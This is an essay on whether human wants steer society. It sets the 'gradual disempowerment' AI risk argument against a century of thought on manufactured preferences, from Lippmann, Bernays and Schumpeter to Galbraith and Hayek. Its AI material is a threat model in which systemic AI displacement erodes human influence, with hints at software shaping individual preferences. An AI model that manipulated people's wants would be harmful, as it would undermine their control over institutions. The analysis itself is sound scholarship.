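# Manufactured wants and the claim that human preferences steer society

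## The claim that human wants steer society, and the objection to it

Someone pays four dollars for a coffee at a café. The owner looks at the day's sales and reorders beans. To fill larger orders, the roaster buys more from an importer, and if prices stay high for long enough, growers plant more coffee. If customers begin asking for tea, their spending shifts and the orders follow some months later. Nobody along this chain needs to know the customer or wish them well. A firm that makes what people won't pay for loses money and eventually closes. This is what economists ordinarily mean when they say that buyers direct production.

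Similar accounts exist for politics and culture, in which voters remove governments they dislike and songs that nobody keeps singing disappear. Together these accounts amount to the general claim that what people want steers their society. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence build on this claim, arguing that AI could end an influence that people have long had and mostly take for granted. An objection much older than AI is that people never had this influence, because producers, advertisers and rulers helped to create the wants that supposedly steered society.

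### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known version of the warning is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors published in January 2025. Most scenarios of AI catastrophe depend on a sudden event, in which a system outwits the people in charge of it or many systems turn on them together. *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes only that AI becomes a better or cheaper choice than a person for one task after another. It argues that people would then gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, without anyone having to seize it.

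The argument starts from the somewhat optimistic premise that the large systems of society are "fairly aligned". In AI research, alignment usually means that an AI system pursues the goals people intended for it. Here it means that institutions broadly reward and produce outcomes that satisfy human preferences. The premise does not imply that these institutions are just or that they satisfy everyone.

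On their account, two things keep institutions in this condition. People act on institutions explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also rely on human labour and thought, which protects people without anybody intending it. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them alive, schooled and reasonably content. In their view, this protection is easy to overlook because no society has ever gone without it. The term "human inputs" can cover everything people supply in these two ways: work, spending, votes, attention, belief and obedience.

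AI weakens both routes. The coffee drinker's four dollars came from a wage, paid by an employer who needed the work. If software does that work for less, the coffee drinker loses the wage and, with it, influence over what cafés, roasters and growers do. People can still vote, but a state that collects its revenue from AI companies and staffs its offices and army with machines loses little by disappointing them. *Position*, the paper's version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, adds decision making, art and even companionship to the list of replaceable human roles.

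Competition drives the process, because a firm that keeps its staff out of loyalty has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and loses customers to it. Changes in one system also spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on influencing public opinion, and so weaken the laws and attitudes that might have protected human work.

To show how much the economy now depends on people, Kulveit and his co-authors cite consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share of income, which has been stable at around 60%.

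*Shares of gross domestic product*, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, supports the spending figure, putting it at 67.8% for the first quarter of 2024. But the figure is a poor gauge of consumers' power. The bureau's annual figures show a share of 81.8% in 1932, when households were poor but businesses had nearly stopped investing, and 62.7% in 1941, when military production was expanding. The share measures how much of a country's output goes to consumers, not how much say they had in what was produced.

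Labour's share no longer looks stable in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a record low in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The series goes back to 1947 and stood at 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) gives 49.6% for the third quarter of 2026 on a narrower measure, which counts only employees' compensation as a share of gross domestic income. The Bureau calculates the share differently from the international dataset behind the paper's 60%, so the Bureau's figures can't be compared directly with that one. The Bureau's own series has fallen about eleven points since 2000. Much of that fall came before firms could hand much work to AI, so it is weak evidence for the paper's forecast, but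 it means that one of the two supports was already weakening.

The paper concedes in a footnote that culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them, which bears more directly on the old objection. Its opening premise judges institutions, including culture, by how well they satisfy those preferences. If culture also shapes the preferences, it partly determines the standard it is then found to meet.

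### Consumer sovereignty

Consumer sovereignty is the doctrine that what consumers choose to buy determines what producers make. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, notes that scholars usually trace the term to William Harold Hutt, an English economist at the University of Cape Town, and his 1936 book *Economists and the Public*. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*, writes that Hutt certainly popularised the term, and by his own account had used it in a manuscript he circulated privately in 1931, but that nobody can be sure he invented it.

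The idea behind the name was older. The American economist Frank Fetter wrote in 1905 that the market is a democracy "where every penny gives a right of vote". Ludwig von Mises, the Austrian economist, argued in 1922 that production has to follow consumers' wishes to stay profitable. An obvious problem with the comparison is that some people have far more pennies than others. Hutt, writing to a colleague in 1932, set this aside as a complication. In the book he argued that the poor make up for much of this inequality by their numbers, since the goods they buy often become cheaper to produce as more people want them.

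Hutt himself defined consumer sovereignty in terms of power. He wrote that the consumer is sovereign so long as he has not handed over to political institutions the power he can exercise by buying or refusing to buy. Persky stresses that Hutt gave only passing attention to whether consumers ended up better off. But Hutt also used the idea as a standard for judging production. In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2019) reproduces, he holds that economists can measure what production achieves only by how far it is "a response to consumers' will". Kulveit and his co-authors use much the same standard when they call institutions fairly aligned.

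As Desmarais-Tremblay shows, Hutt wrote that other people and groups mould a person's tastes, sometimes on purpose. He doubted that persuasive advertising was socially useful, and he deplored the taste of his own day. He still defended consumer sovereignty, because he meant it as an ideal about who ought to hold power over production, and it did not require consumers to be wise or original. Frederic Benham, who taught at the London School of Economics, answered the worry about advertising in a 1938 textbook. Slaves may advise and cajole a monarch, he wrote, but "he remains a monarch none the less". Twenty years later the economist John Kenneth Galbraith drew the opposite conclusion from the fact that others shape people's tastes.

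### Endogenous preferences

Economists use the term endogenous preferences for wants that a system partly produces but that are supposed to direct it or judge its results. An exogenous preference comes from outside the system, and economists take it as given. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) illustrates the exogenous assumption with the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who asked readers to imagine men springing out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and without any dealings with one another. Bowles says most economists had followed Hobbes and never asked how people come to want what they do.

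Bowles uses the word "preference" broadly, to mean any attribute of a person that, together with their beliefs and abilities, accounts for what they do. Values, habits and addictions therefore count along with tastes. He also distinguishes a change of preference from a change of behaviour. If the café doubles its price and the customer switches to tap water, the incentive has changed but the preference may not have. If ten years in an office with a free espresso machine have left the customer unable to get through a Sunday without espresso, the preference has changed, because it now explains what the customer does away from the office.

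Coffee is also a good example because anyone who enjoys it black has learned to. The psychologists Clark McCauley, Paul Rozin and Barry Schwartz, whom Bowles quotes, say that a dislike of bitter tastes is one of the few innate human reactions, and that adults have acquired nearly all their other likes and dislikes.

Bowles compares most of this learning to picking up an accent. People come to like what they encounter often, copy those around them, and carry habits from one part of life into another. He cites a 1965 experiment in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave groups different sets of tasks. In under four hours, the tasks shifted participants' attitudes on matters nobody had mentioned to them, including abstract values about the individual and society. Advertising and political indoctrination shape preferences too, but Bowles judged that where studies existed, other influences looked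 at least as powerful.

Endogenous preferences are therefore a much wider class than manufactured demand, which a seller or ruler worked to create. A woman who drinks coffee because her parents did has an endogenous preference, but perhaps nobody set out to give it to her.

Preferences and markets influence each other. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* includes this mutual influence in a mathematical model of a whole economy, using attitudes to risk as its example. In the model, preferences help to determine market outcomes, while exposure to market risks forms people's attitudes to risk, so it makes little sense to ask whether the preferences or the markets came first.

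### The objection

The objection takes this circle and turns it against the warning about AI. In its barest form it has two premises and two conclusions:

1. A want steers a system only if it comes from outside that system.
2. Human wants formed inside the economy, culture and the state.
3. So people never steered the economy, culture or the state by what they wanted.
4. So AI takes nothing away from people when it weakens the link between their wants and what society does.

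A thermostat shows why someone might accept the opening premise. A person in the room controls the furnace by turning the dial. Suppose the furnace instead has a motor that turns the dial. The temperature will match the setting as well as before, perhaps better, and an inspector who compared the two would find nothing wrong, but nobody in the room is choosing the temperature. The objector thinks that markets and elections have always been more or less like this, and that a close match between what people want and what they get proves nothing about who is in charge.

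That premise is about what steering means, so no survey or experiment could settle it. Evidence can count for or against the claim that people's wants formed inside the system, because that claim is about history and psychology. An objector would have to broaden the claim to answer the whole disempowerment argument, which rests on people's work as well as their votes and purchases. The objector could say that schools, employers and churches taught people to work and obey, just as advertisers taught them to buy.

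People also disagree about what would be lost. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, a 2026 essay that develops the disempowerment argument, counts it as a loss whenever people, or values they endorse, have less causal influence over the systems they live in. A want that somebody else created can still be a cause, as it was when growers planted more coffee because of it. The objector answers that the motor-driven dial is a cause too. The essay also describes what people buy and click on as an imperfect proxy for what they actually want, so competition can serve the proxy faithfully and still leave them worse off.

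The objection is easy to confuse with another complaint about the same starting point. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, also from 2026, objects that Kulveit and his co-authors assert that institutions are fairly aligned without showing it. It cites a study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002 and concluded that a majority generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites or organised interests. This complaint is that people don't get what they want, whereas the older objection would stand even if governments and firms gave them everything they asked for.

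The claim that society makes our wants can be weak or strong. Some people mean only that wants have social origins. The coffee drinker, for example, would probably have ordered tea if he or she had been raised in a house where everyone drank it. Hutt accepted this, Bowles does too, and it would be hard to find anyone who denies it. But an objector can get from this weak claim to the conclusion about AI only by reading the opening premise so strictly that no want learned from other people steers society.

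Others mean that the system produces only part of what people want. Some of the demand for coffee exists because of the advertisements, the café on every corner and the machine at work, and some would exist without them. The dispute is then about how much of a want comes from the system, which may well differ between drinks, political candidates and beliefs. The conclusion about AI also becomes a matter of degree, since people did steer society to the extent that their wants did not come from the system, and they could still lose that much influence.

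The most radical claim is that the system alone produces people's wants. On this view, if firms, broadcasters and officials had spent the century promoting roasted chicory, customers would now ask for it with the same conviction. The comparison with the self-turning dial is then exact, and the conclusion that AI takes nothing away depends least on a strict definition of steering. This claim is also the most vulnerable to counterevidence, because its defenders have to explain every heavily promoted product that people declined to buy and every official creed that people recited in public but never came to believe.

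## 1922 to 1942: propaganda, public relations and the manufactured will

Political writers had worked out the objection more than thirty years before Galbraith applied it to shopping. They had lived through the First World War, when governments on both sides managed what their own citizens read and believed. After that, it was harder to assume that public opinion originated with the public and guided governments.

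### Pictures of a world out of sight

*Public Opinion* (1922), by the American journalist Walter Lippmann, begins with an island where a few English, French and German people lived in 1914. It had no cable, and the mail steamer came once every sixty days. In mid-September the islanders learned that their countries had been at war for over six weeks. The islanders had gone on behaving as friends during that time.

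Lippmann thought that most people, most of the time, act on a picture of the world, which he called a pseudo-environment, because nobody can observe a foreign war or a national economy directly. Their actions still take effect in the real world, so they can do a lot of harm before they find out that the picture is false.

Lippmann took his main example of someone supplying the picture from the memoirs of the officer who edited the French army's communiqués during the battle of Verdun in 1916. On one of the worst evenings, generals argued over a few hundred words for the next day's papers. They chose a phrase implying that the army had foreseen the German attack, although it had not dug supporting trenches or put up enough barbed wire.

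A few days later some German soldiers found the door of Fort Douaumont open and captured the handful of men inside. French headquarters had no idea how the fort had fallen, so it made up a battle with very heavy German losses. Military writers in the press concluded that French troops had the fort surrounded, and soon began to ask why the starving German garrison didn't give up, so the press bureau had to ask them to drop the subject.

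Lippmann held that propaganda in the strict sense needs a barrier between the public and the event. People who can see the event for themselves may misunderstand it, but nobody else can decide how. Even an army can't keep the barrier complete, because the enemy publishes communiqués too and soldiers talk when home on leave.

Lippmann was also struck by how much work it took to reach everybody. The United States government's wartime campaign, under George Creel, used 75,000 volunteer speakers, who gave more than 755,000 short talks. Lippmann believed that the campaign had very largely succeeded in giving the country something like a single opinion about the war, though he offered only his own judgement as evidence. He added that nothing on that scale existed in peacetime.

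Peacetime leaders shape opinion more subtly. They control what the public learns from files and meetings, so every official is to some degree a censor. They also know that a popular feeling, such as anger about high prices, is compatible with many policies. A leader who voices the feeling convincingly can attach his own programme to it, and the crowd will often accept the programme as what it wanted all along. Lippmann called this the manufacture of consent. He regarded it as a very old art that psychological research and modern communications had greatly improved, so that "the old constants of our thinking have become variables". Economists would now call such political preferences endogenous.

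But most of Lippmann's examples concern beliefs, and it matters for the objection whether a propagandist changes what people believe or what they want. A shopkeeper in Brest wanted France to win just as much after reading the communiqué as before. In the thermostat example, this person still controls the dial, but someone else has tampered with the thermometer. Lippmann's remedy, independent bodies of experts who would make the unseen facts intelligible to decision-makers, suits that problem. Better facts would help much less if the propagandist had created the person's wants.

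Lippmann also saw limits to persuasion. In general, he thought, leaders have a free hand where a policy's burdens are distant, hidden or delayed, as in foreign affairs, and much less of one where people feel the burdens themselves. A nation may come to believe that higher freight rates will make its railways prosper, but whether they do depends on whether customers, months later, want a new hat enough to pay what it then costs. French soldiers had heard many promises of victory by 1917, and after one more failed offensive some of them mutinied.

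### Bernays and the cigarette march

Edward Bernays, a public relations consultant in New York, accepted much of this description and defended the practice. Bernays (1928) wrote on the first page of *Propaganda* that people who know how to manipulate the public's habits and opinions form an "invisible government" that is the real ruling power in the United States. He thought a mass democracy could not do without it.

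Bernays argued that free choice is unworkable until somebody narrows it. In his account, Americans found early on that if they each voted for whomever they liked, among hundreds of possible candidates, the result would be confusion, so they let party machines reduce the field to two or three. Nor could a shopper practically price and chemically test every soap on sale. Committees of wise men could choose everybody's rulers, clothes and food, but Americans had preferred open competition, and in a country of 120 million people competitors needed propaganda to be noticed. Bernays therefore judged a piece of propaganda by the merit of its cause and the accuracy of its information.

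Bernays's argument about confusion has some merit, since nobody has time to investigate everything. But it justifies only a party cutting a list of candidates to two, not a consultant being paid to make one of the two look better. He also writes repeatedly that society has "consented" to the arrangement, without saying when anyone asked for its consent. By his own account, most people have never heard of those who govern them in this way, which makes it hard for them to consent.

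To show propaganda's reach, Bernays classed four of the eight main stories on a *New York Times* front page as propaganda, including a State Department report on China and a report by Herbert Hoover on living standards. He defined propaganda as any sustained effort to shape events to influence the public's relations with an enterprise, idea or group. By that definition, the count shows that organisations sought and got publicity, but not that readers changed their minds.

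Bernays's best-known campaign looks at first like better evidence. The American Historical Association (2017) recounts that in 1929 American women could respectably smoke at home and in some public places, such as hotel lobbies, but not in the street. George Washington Hill, the president of the American Tobacco Company, hired Bernays to end that taboo. Bernays consulted the psychoanalyst A. A. Brill. According to Bernays's 1965 memoir, quoted in American Heritage, Brill told him that some women regarded cigarettes as symbols of freedom, and supplied the phrase "torches of freedom". Bernays then arranged, with the help of the feminist Ruth Hale, for ten young women to smoke as they walked down Fifth Avenue on Easter Sunday.

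History Today's *Edward Bernays* points out that the press reports named neither Bernays nor American Tobacco. A reader who took the walk for a protest could not have learned from the newspaper that a cigarette company was behind it. This was a small example of the barrier Lippmann described between the public and the event.

Murphree (2015), in *Edward Bernays's 1929 “Torches of Freedom” march*, went back to the news coverage of the march. Bernays had staged the event carefully, and newspapers reported it, but far less admiringly than he claimed. Some reporters suspected a publicity stunt, and others wrote that hardly anyone had noticed the smokers. Murphree calls the idea that the press fell for it in a significant way a myth that Bernays himself promoted. He also doubts that the march had the influence that Bernays and others suggested, though marketing textbooks still repeat that it set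 off a national debate and led women to smoke in public.

Murphree's findings can't prove that the march had no effect, because newspaper coverage doesn't measure how many women smoked, but they remove most of the reason to think it had a large one. Even if the legend were true, it would be a poor example of a want created from nothing. Hill was concerned with where women smoked, which implies that a fair number already did, and Brill's advice was useful only if women wanted equality before any cigarette company took an interest in it. At most, Bernays tied cigarettes to an existing desire for equality, which other people had spent decades fighting for.

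The story also gives us reason to give less weight to persuaders' accounts of their own success. Bernays made his living from clients who believed he could move the public, so he gained whenever his success was retold. Critics who cite him as proof of advertising's power are relying on his own account of what he achieved.

### Dewey's reply

The American philosopher John Dewey agreed with Lippmann that citizens were badly confused about public affairs, but disagreed about what followed from this. *The Public and Its Problems* (Dewey, 1927), which grew out of lectures he gave in Ohio in January 1926, begins by defining a public as the people whom other people's dealings affect indirectly, and seriously enough that they need some way of dealing with the consequences. If a tannery sells leather to a shoemaker, the two can settle the terms themselves, but the families downstream who drink the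 water the tannery pollutes are a public, whether or not they know it yet.

Dewey thought public opinion seemed so empty and easy to manipulate because people with a common interest often had not yet discovered it, and so had no settled opinion about it. Industry and trade had spread the consequences of what people do so widely that those affected could not trace the cause or find one another.

His remedy was inquiry combined with communication. Investigators would trace the consequences and publish them in a form people would want to read, and those affected would discuss the findings, largely face to face, until they could say what they wanted done. He doubted that experts could do this on the public's behalf. Only the wearer knows that a shoe pinches and where, even if the shoemaker may know best how to repair it, and experts who stop hearing from the public end up serving their own interests.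 In the chapter *Search for the Great Community*, he argued that democracy had to reach into families, schools, industry and religion as well as government, because people learn to form opinions with others in those settings.

The objection's opening premise is that a want steers a system only if it comes from outside, but the wants of Dewey's public form entirely inside society. The families downstream come to want a cleaner river by talking to neighbours and reading a report, and may even have been proud of the tannery until then. On Dewey's view, the new want is theirs because they reached it by finding out what was happening to them and could revise it if they learned more.

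This answer is attractive, but it describes what a public would need without giving much reason to expect the public to get it. The tannery can pay somebody to write to the newspaper every week, while the families have to investigate in their spare time. Dewey knew he had not solved this. He called the problem an intellectual one, to be worked out before anyone redesigned the machinery of government, and he mostly did not propose a redesign himself.

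### Schumpeter's manufactured will

Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist who taught at Harvard, had far less faith in citizens. His *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) gave the objection its most influential political form. He attacked the belief that the people hold definite opinions on public questions and elect representatives to carry them out. In the chapter *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, he argued that this would require citizens to have a will of their own, formed independently of pressure groups and propaganda. Opinions that others impose on them "obviously do not qualify for ultimate data of the democratic process". His argument applies to votes very nearly the same premise that wants come from outside.

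Schumpeter then argued that people put less disciplined effort into politics than into a game of bridge. A bridge player has a definite task and clear rules, and suffers for a mistake within minutes, with no doubt about who made it. A citizen thinking about foreign policy belongs to a committee made up of the whole nation. No decision depends noticeably on this one member, and if the policy fails, nobody will trace the failure to his or her vote. Schumpeter didn't think that education cured this. A lawyer who picks apart every claim in a brief will read the political news in the evening without applying any of the same tests, because no outcome depends on how carefully he or she reads it.

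People who think so loosely would act on prejudice and impulse even if nobody tried to influence them. But their inattention also makes them easier to influence for what Schumpeter called groups with an axe to grind, including professional politicians, business interests and idealists. These groups choose which facts to publish, repeat assertions until they sound familiar, and attach pleasant or unpleasant associations to a name. Schumpeter held that they can shape the popular will this way and, within very wide limits, create it. Politicians then invoke this manufactured will as the will of the people, though it is "the product and not the motive power of the political process".

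Schumpeter said that these were the techniques of advertising, but he thought they worked much better on voters than on shoppers. A picture of the prettiest girl who ever lived won't keep up the sales of a bad cigarette for long, because smokers try the cigarette. Most voters can't try a war or a trade treaty without much risk before choosing it, and afterwards they can seldom tell which effects came from the decision. Lincoln may have been right that nobody can fool all the people all the time, but Schumpeter replied that history is a series of short runs. The public may fight a war because of a deception that it sees through only ten years later.

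He called the desire for shoes a genuine want, even though producers had probably helped to create it by offering attractive shoes and campaigning for them. His reason was that buyers know quite exactly which shoes they want, and long experience has corrected most of their early mistakes. In a footnote he conceded that all genuine wants are products of past influences, including propaganda. He counted a want as genuine if, at a given moment, it existed independently of attempts to manufacture it.

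This is much weaker than requiring wants to come from outside society, and more plausible. Oddly, though, it seems to let a manufactured opinion become genuine just by outlasting the campaign that produced it. Schumpeter admitted that the distinction was difficult and would not work in every case.

Schumpeter applied the idea of a manufactured will mainly to large questions far from daily life, roughly where Lippmann had said leaders have a free hand. He thought people have fairly definite wishes about street cleaning or the town hall, and respond promptly to any national measure that benefits them financially, even if they judge their long-run interests badly. So he held that politics produces part of what voters want, perhaps most of it on some questions. His evidence was thin even for this limited claim. Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, describes it as personal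 impressions and armchair speculation, and attempts to measure propaganda's effects came later.

### Whether a veto is enough

Schumpeter still saw a role for elections. He redefined democracy as a method in which would-be leaders compete for votes and the people accept or reject them. He thought voters should leave politics to the politicians between elections, and he disapproved even of bombarding members of parliament with letters and telegrams. He added that even the choice voters make at an election does not come from their own initiative, because candidates and parties shape it.

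Schumpeter's account leaves voters with a veto, and his favourite example suggests that it can be a powerful one. In 1879 Benjamin Disraeli's British government had just achieved a diplomatic triumph and had every reason to expect re-election. William Gladstone, who had given up the leadership of the opposition Liberals years before, toured the country speaking about Turkish atrocities and roused such feeling that the Liberals won heavily in 1880. Schumpeter told the story to show that leaders make public opinion, but the opinion Gladstone made also removed a government that controlled the state and wanted to stay in power.

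Ingham uses this gap between making an opinion and acting on it to argue that Schumpeter's conclusion doesn't follow. He asks the reader to imagine an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank. The banker fears for his job and adopts whatever policy he thinks the autocrat wants. The autocrat therefore controls monetary policy, even in years when he has no opinion about it. On this definition, people control a policy if it would change whenever they wanted it to, so voters can control policy even if they are as indifferent as Schumpeter said they were.

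Suppose next that the autocrat has an adviser who can convince him of anything about the effects of a policy. The autocrat's opinion is now manufactured, but the policy still depends on it, which is why the adviser bothers to deceive him. The autocrat loses control over the results. Ingham compares him to someone ignorant of finance who makes all his own investment decisions on a dishonest adviser's word, and who therefore controls his portfolio but no longer controls when he can retire.

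Ingham concedes that if an adviser could make an autocrat want any policy whatever, the adviser would govern and the autocrat would no longer rule in any sense worth defending. Likewise, the people rule only if nobody else has that much control over what they want. Influence falls well short of this, and Ingham sees no reason to expect such control where politics is genuinely competitive, since a politician who can sway voters has rivals trying to sway them the other way.

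If he is right, the objection's opening premise is too strict. A want that came from inside the system can still steer it, as long as no single person or group inside the system can set that want at will. People would still have had influence to lose, even if others had helped form their opinions.

How much influence voters have is a separate question. Hutt's sovereign consumer only buys or refuses to buy, so anyone who thinks that shoppers steer production can hardly dismiss the voter's veto for being only a veto. But a shopper uses the veto daily, on one product at a time, and quickly finds out whether the product was any good. A voter uses it every few years on a whole government with dozens of policies, and may never find out which of them worked.

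Competition also protects voters only where the competitors differ. Schumpeter noted that a government and its opposition sometimes tacitly agree to leave an awkward issue alone, and replacing one with the other then changes nothing on that issue. The veto is probably a weak form of steering, since it lets voters reject what they have found intolerable but does little to help them choose an alternative.

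### Constituencies that representatives make

Some later theorists accept most of Schumpeter's description but deny that it is bad news. One is the political scientist Lisa Disch, whose *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011) starts from what she calls the dilemma of democratic competence. Researchers expect representatives to respond to what citizens want, but find that what citizens want depends on the context in which politicians and others put the question. Disch thinks the fault lies in this expectation, though many conclude that something is wrong with the citizens.

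The expectation assumes that people settle their preferences before they look for someone to represent them. Disch argues that groups often form, and work out what their interests are, in response to proposals from above. People who rent their homes in a city may differ in age, income and religion and never think of themselves as having a common cause until a candidate campaigns for "the tenants". Schumpeter had allowed for something similar when he wrote that the wishes of the unemployed can lie dormant for decades until a leader calls them to life. In her book *Making Constituencies*, Disch argues that representation helps to decide which groups a society divides into, and she rejects the idea of a dormant group waiting to be woken.

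Disch considers this compatible with democracy because people want more from representatives than obedience. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), she described a tension between wanting to control representatives and wanting them to be creative. A delegate who only carries out instructions can't bring out anything voters had not already imagined.

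Disch can't judge representatives by how faithfully they copy existing preferences, so she proposes another standard, which she calls reflexivity. Roughly, a political system is reflexive if, as a whole, it keeps prompting people to examine and dispute what representatives claim on their behalf. The tenants' candidate meets this standard if rival politicians, newspapers and the tenants themselves can readily answer that rent control isn't what tenants need. Like Dewey, Disch cares less about where an opinion came from than about whether people have a chance to correct it.

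The standard is demanding, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure it. If representation does so much to decide which groups exist, it is also hard to say what a dishonest representative has got wrong about a group. And some people are of no use to any politician's coalition, so nobody campaigns for them and they may never come to see themselves as a group with something to object to.

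## 1958 to 1967: Galbraith's dependence effect and Hayek's reply

Schumpeter had thought that advertisers had much less influence over shoppers than propagandists had over voters. John Kenneth Galbraith, a Harvard economist who had been one of the American government's chief price controllers during the Second World War, thought shoppers in a country as rich as the United States were less independent than that. *The Affluent Society* (Galbraith, 1958) argued that businesses create a large part of the demand they satisfy, so economists were wrong to judge a society by how much it produced.

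Galbraith's practical complaint was that Americans owned expensive televisions but sent their children to poor schools, and kept clean houses on filthy streets. The usual defence was that people bought televisions because they wanted them, and that economists had no business telling them to want something else. He set out to show that this defence fails on its own terms.

### The dependence effect

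Economists already accepted that each further unit of a good is worth less to its owner than the one before. This principle, called diminishing marginal utility, seemed to support Galbraith. An extra loaf may keep a poor family from going hungry, while a rich family would probably throw it away. Galbraith thought it obviously followed that production as a whole matters less as a country gets richer, and he described how economists had avoided that conclusion. They refused to call any purchase more necessary than another. They noted that a family with enough bread buys something else, and that its first radio may please it as much as its first loaf did. They also denied that anyone can compare a man's satisfaction today with his satisfaction twenty years ago, when he was poorer and in effect a different man.

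Galbraith found this contrary to common sense but conceded that he could not disprove it, since nobody can prove that hunger hurts more than envy of a neighbour's new car. So he asked instead where a rich country's additional wants come from. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. More production is valuable because it satisfies urgent wants.
2. A want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it. Above all, the process that satisfies the want must not have created it.
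3. In a rich society, production creates many of the wants that it satisfies.
4. So nobody can justify that part of production by pointing to the wants it satisfies.

Galbraith explained the second step with a story about a man attacked every morning by demons, who fill him with a passion sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash. Anyone would approve of his hurrying to find whatever quieted them. But if he had bred the demons himself, and every purchase roused them to greater efforts, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith compared people who praise production for satisfying the wants it creates to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel it is turning itself.

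A passion for chamber pots is absurd in both versions of the story, but in the first version Galbraith fully supports satisfying it. He wrote that wants can have bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins and still deserve satisfaction. David Henderson emphasises this in Econlib's entry on Galbraith, because many readers liked the book for attacking showy consumption, which it did not do. Galbraith objected only to counting the satisfaction of a want as an achievement when the process that satisfied the want had also produced it.

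The third step is a claim about how the economy works. Galbraith argued that production creates wants in two ways, one passive and one active. The passive way requires no intent, as when one family buys a car and the neighbours begin to want one. He cited John Maynard Keynes, who had distinguished needs people feel whatever others have from needs to be ahead of others, and had said the second kind may be insatiable. He also cited the economist James Duesenberry, who held that Americans judged one another by their standard of living, so the desire for better goods could drive spending more strongly than the needs those goods were supposed to meet. The active way is advertising and salesmanship. Galbraith wrote that their main function is to create wants that did not exist before, and a later edition of the book put American spending on advertising at about $110 billion for 1987.

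That figure shows that companies thought advertising worth paying for, but not what effect it had on people's wants. Galbraith allowed that some of the money was spent on taking customers from rivals. He also argued that a hungry man doesn't have to be told that he needs food, so if an advertiser has to tell people that they need something, they can't need it very badly. This doesn't follow, because someone with undiagnosed diabetes urgently needs insulin but has no desire for it until a doctor explains why.

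Galbraith called this pattern the dependence effect, meaning that as a society gets richer, the process that satisfies wants increasingly creates them. He concluded cautiously that economists can no longer assume people are better off when production is higher. He also made the bolder claim that some demand exists only because producers contrived it, and that the goods meeting this demand would therefore have no utility without that contrivance.

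The bold conclusion holds only if all that matters is the gap between what people want and what they own. Suppose a family owns ten things and wants twelve. Production rises until the family owns fifteen, but by then neighbours and advertisers have raised the number it wants to seventeen, so it is still two short. If only this shortfall matters, the extra production has gained the family nothing, and the squirrel wheel is a fair comparison. But if the family also enjoys the five new things, it is better off than before, even though it would never have missed them.

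### Hayek on literature

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist known for criticizing socialist planning, replied in 1961 with a three-page article, "The Non Sequitur of the 'Dependence Effect'" (reprinted in DiLorenzo, *Hayek for the 21st Century*, 2025). Hayek began by agreeing that people would not want most of what they want if nobody produced it. He wrote that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. People learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it, he argued, in the most primitive cultures as well as in 1950s America.

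Hayek denied that a want's origin shows how important it is. If desires were unimportant because they are not innate, he argued, then everything human culture has achieved would be unimportant too. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen, Anthony Trollope and C. P. Snow did not originate with him. Schools deliberately teach children to like literature, and even employ writers to help. Applying Galbraith's formula to schools, Hayek asked whether a pupil's love of poetry has zero utility because a teacher contrived it.

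The example meets both conditions in Galbraith's second step. A taste for novels does not originate with the reader, and the production of novels creates the want that novels satisfy. The example therefore refutes the second step as Galbraith stated it, and with it the bold conclusion. The cautious conclusion survives, because the fact that some wants people learn from producers are worth having doesn't show that all of them are, or that people must be better off whenever production rises.

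The demon story also describes something real, although Galbraith applied it too broadly. A reader who discovers Austen gains a pleasure she didn't have before. A man who buys mouthwash because an advertisement made him anxious about his breath may only return to how he felt before he saw it. Producers created both wants, so the difference is in what satisfying them does for the person. Neither Galbraith nor Hayek showed which kind of want advertising mostly creates.

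DiLorenzo calls the article a complete demolition of Galbraith's system and says Galbraith held that only innate needs are useful. Galbraith's phrase about wants being "original" with the person is easy to read that way, but he never said that learned wants in general are worthless, and he argued against private extravagance partly to support schools and libraries.

A reviewer in Partisan Review (1958) had suggested that much of this dispute was unnecessary. The reviewer wrote that the last few goods affluent America produced were much less urgent than the last few produced a hundred years earlier, whether they met spontaneous wants or created ones, and that most people would say so if asked. That seems right, but it returns to comparing satisfactions at different times, which economists had ruled out and Galbraith had been trying to avoid.

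### Influence and control

Hayek's other argument bears more directly on whether wants steer production. He accused Galbraith of using vague expressions, such as that wants "depend on" production or are its "fruits", which suggest that producers determine what consumers want without quite saying so. Hayek accepted that producers influence wants. Where people have no firm habits, he wrote, they find out what they want by looking at what neighbours do and at goods in shops, catalogues and advertisements, then choosing what they like best.

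Hayek argued that no single producer can determine what consumers want. Each producer tries to, but its success also depends on what the other producers do and on many influences unrelated to producers. Producers don't coordinate their efforts, which together are only one part of the surroundings in which people's tastes develop. The consumer still chooses among all the offers. Even if each person heard from only one producer, he added, the example of other people would soon outweigh that producer's pressure.

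Hayek then conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want. He thought producers couldn't do this and spent little time on the point, but the concession limits his position, and that limit matters again now that software can address each buyer separately.

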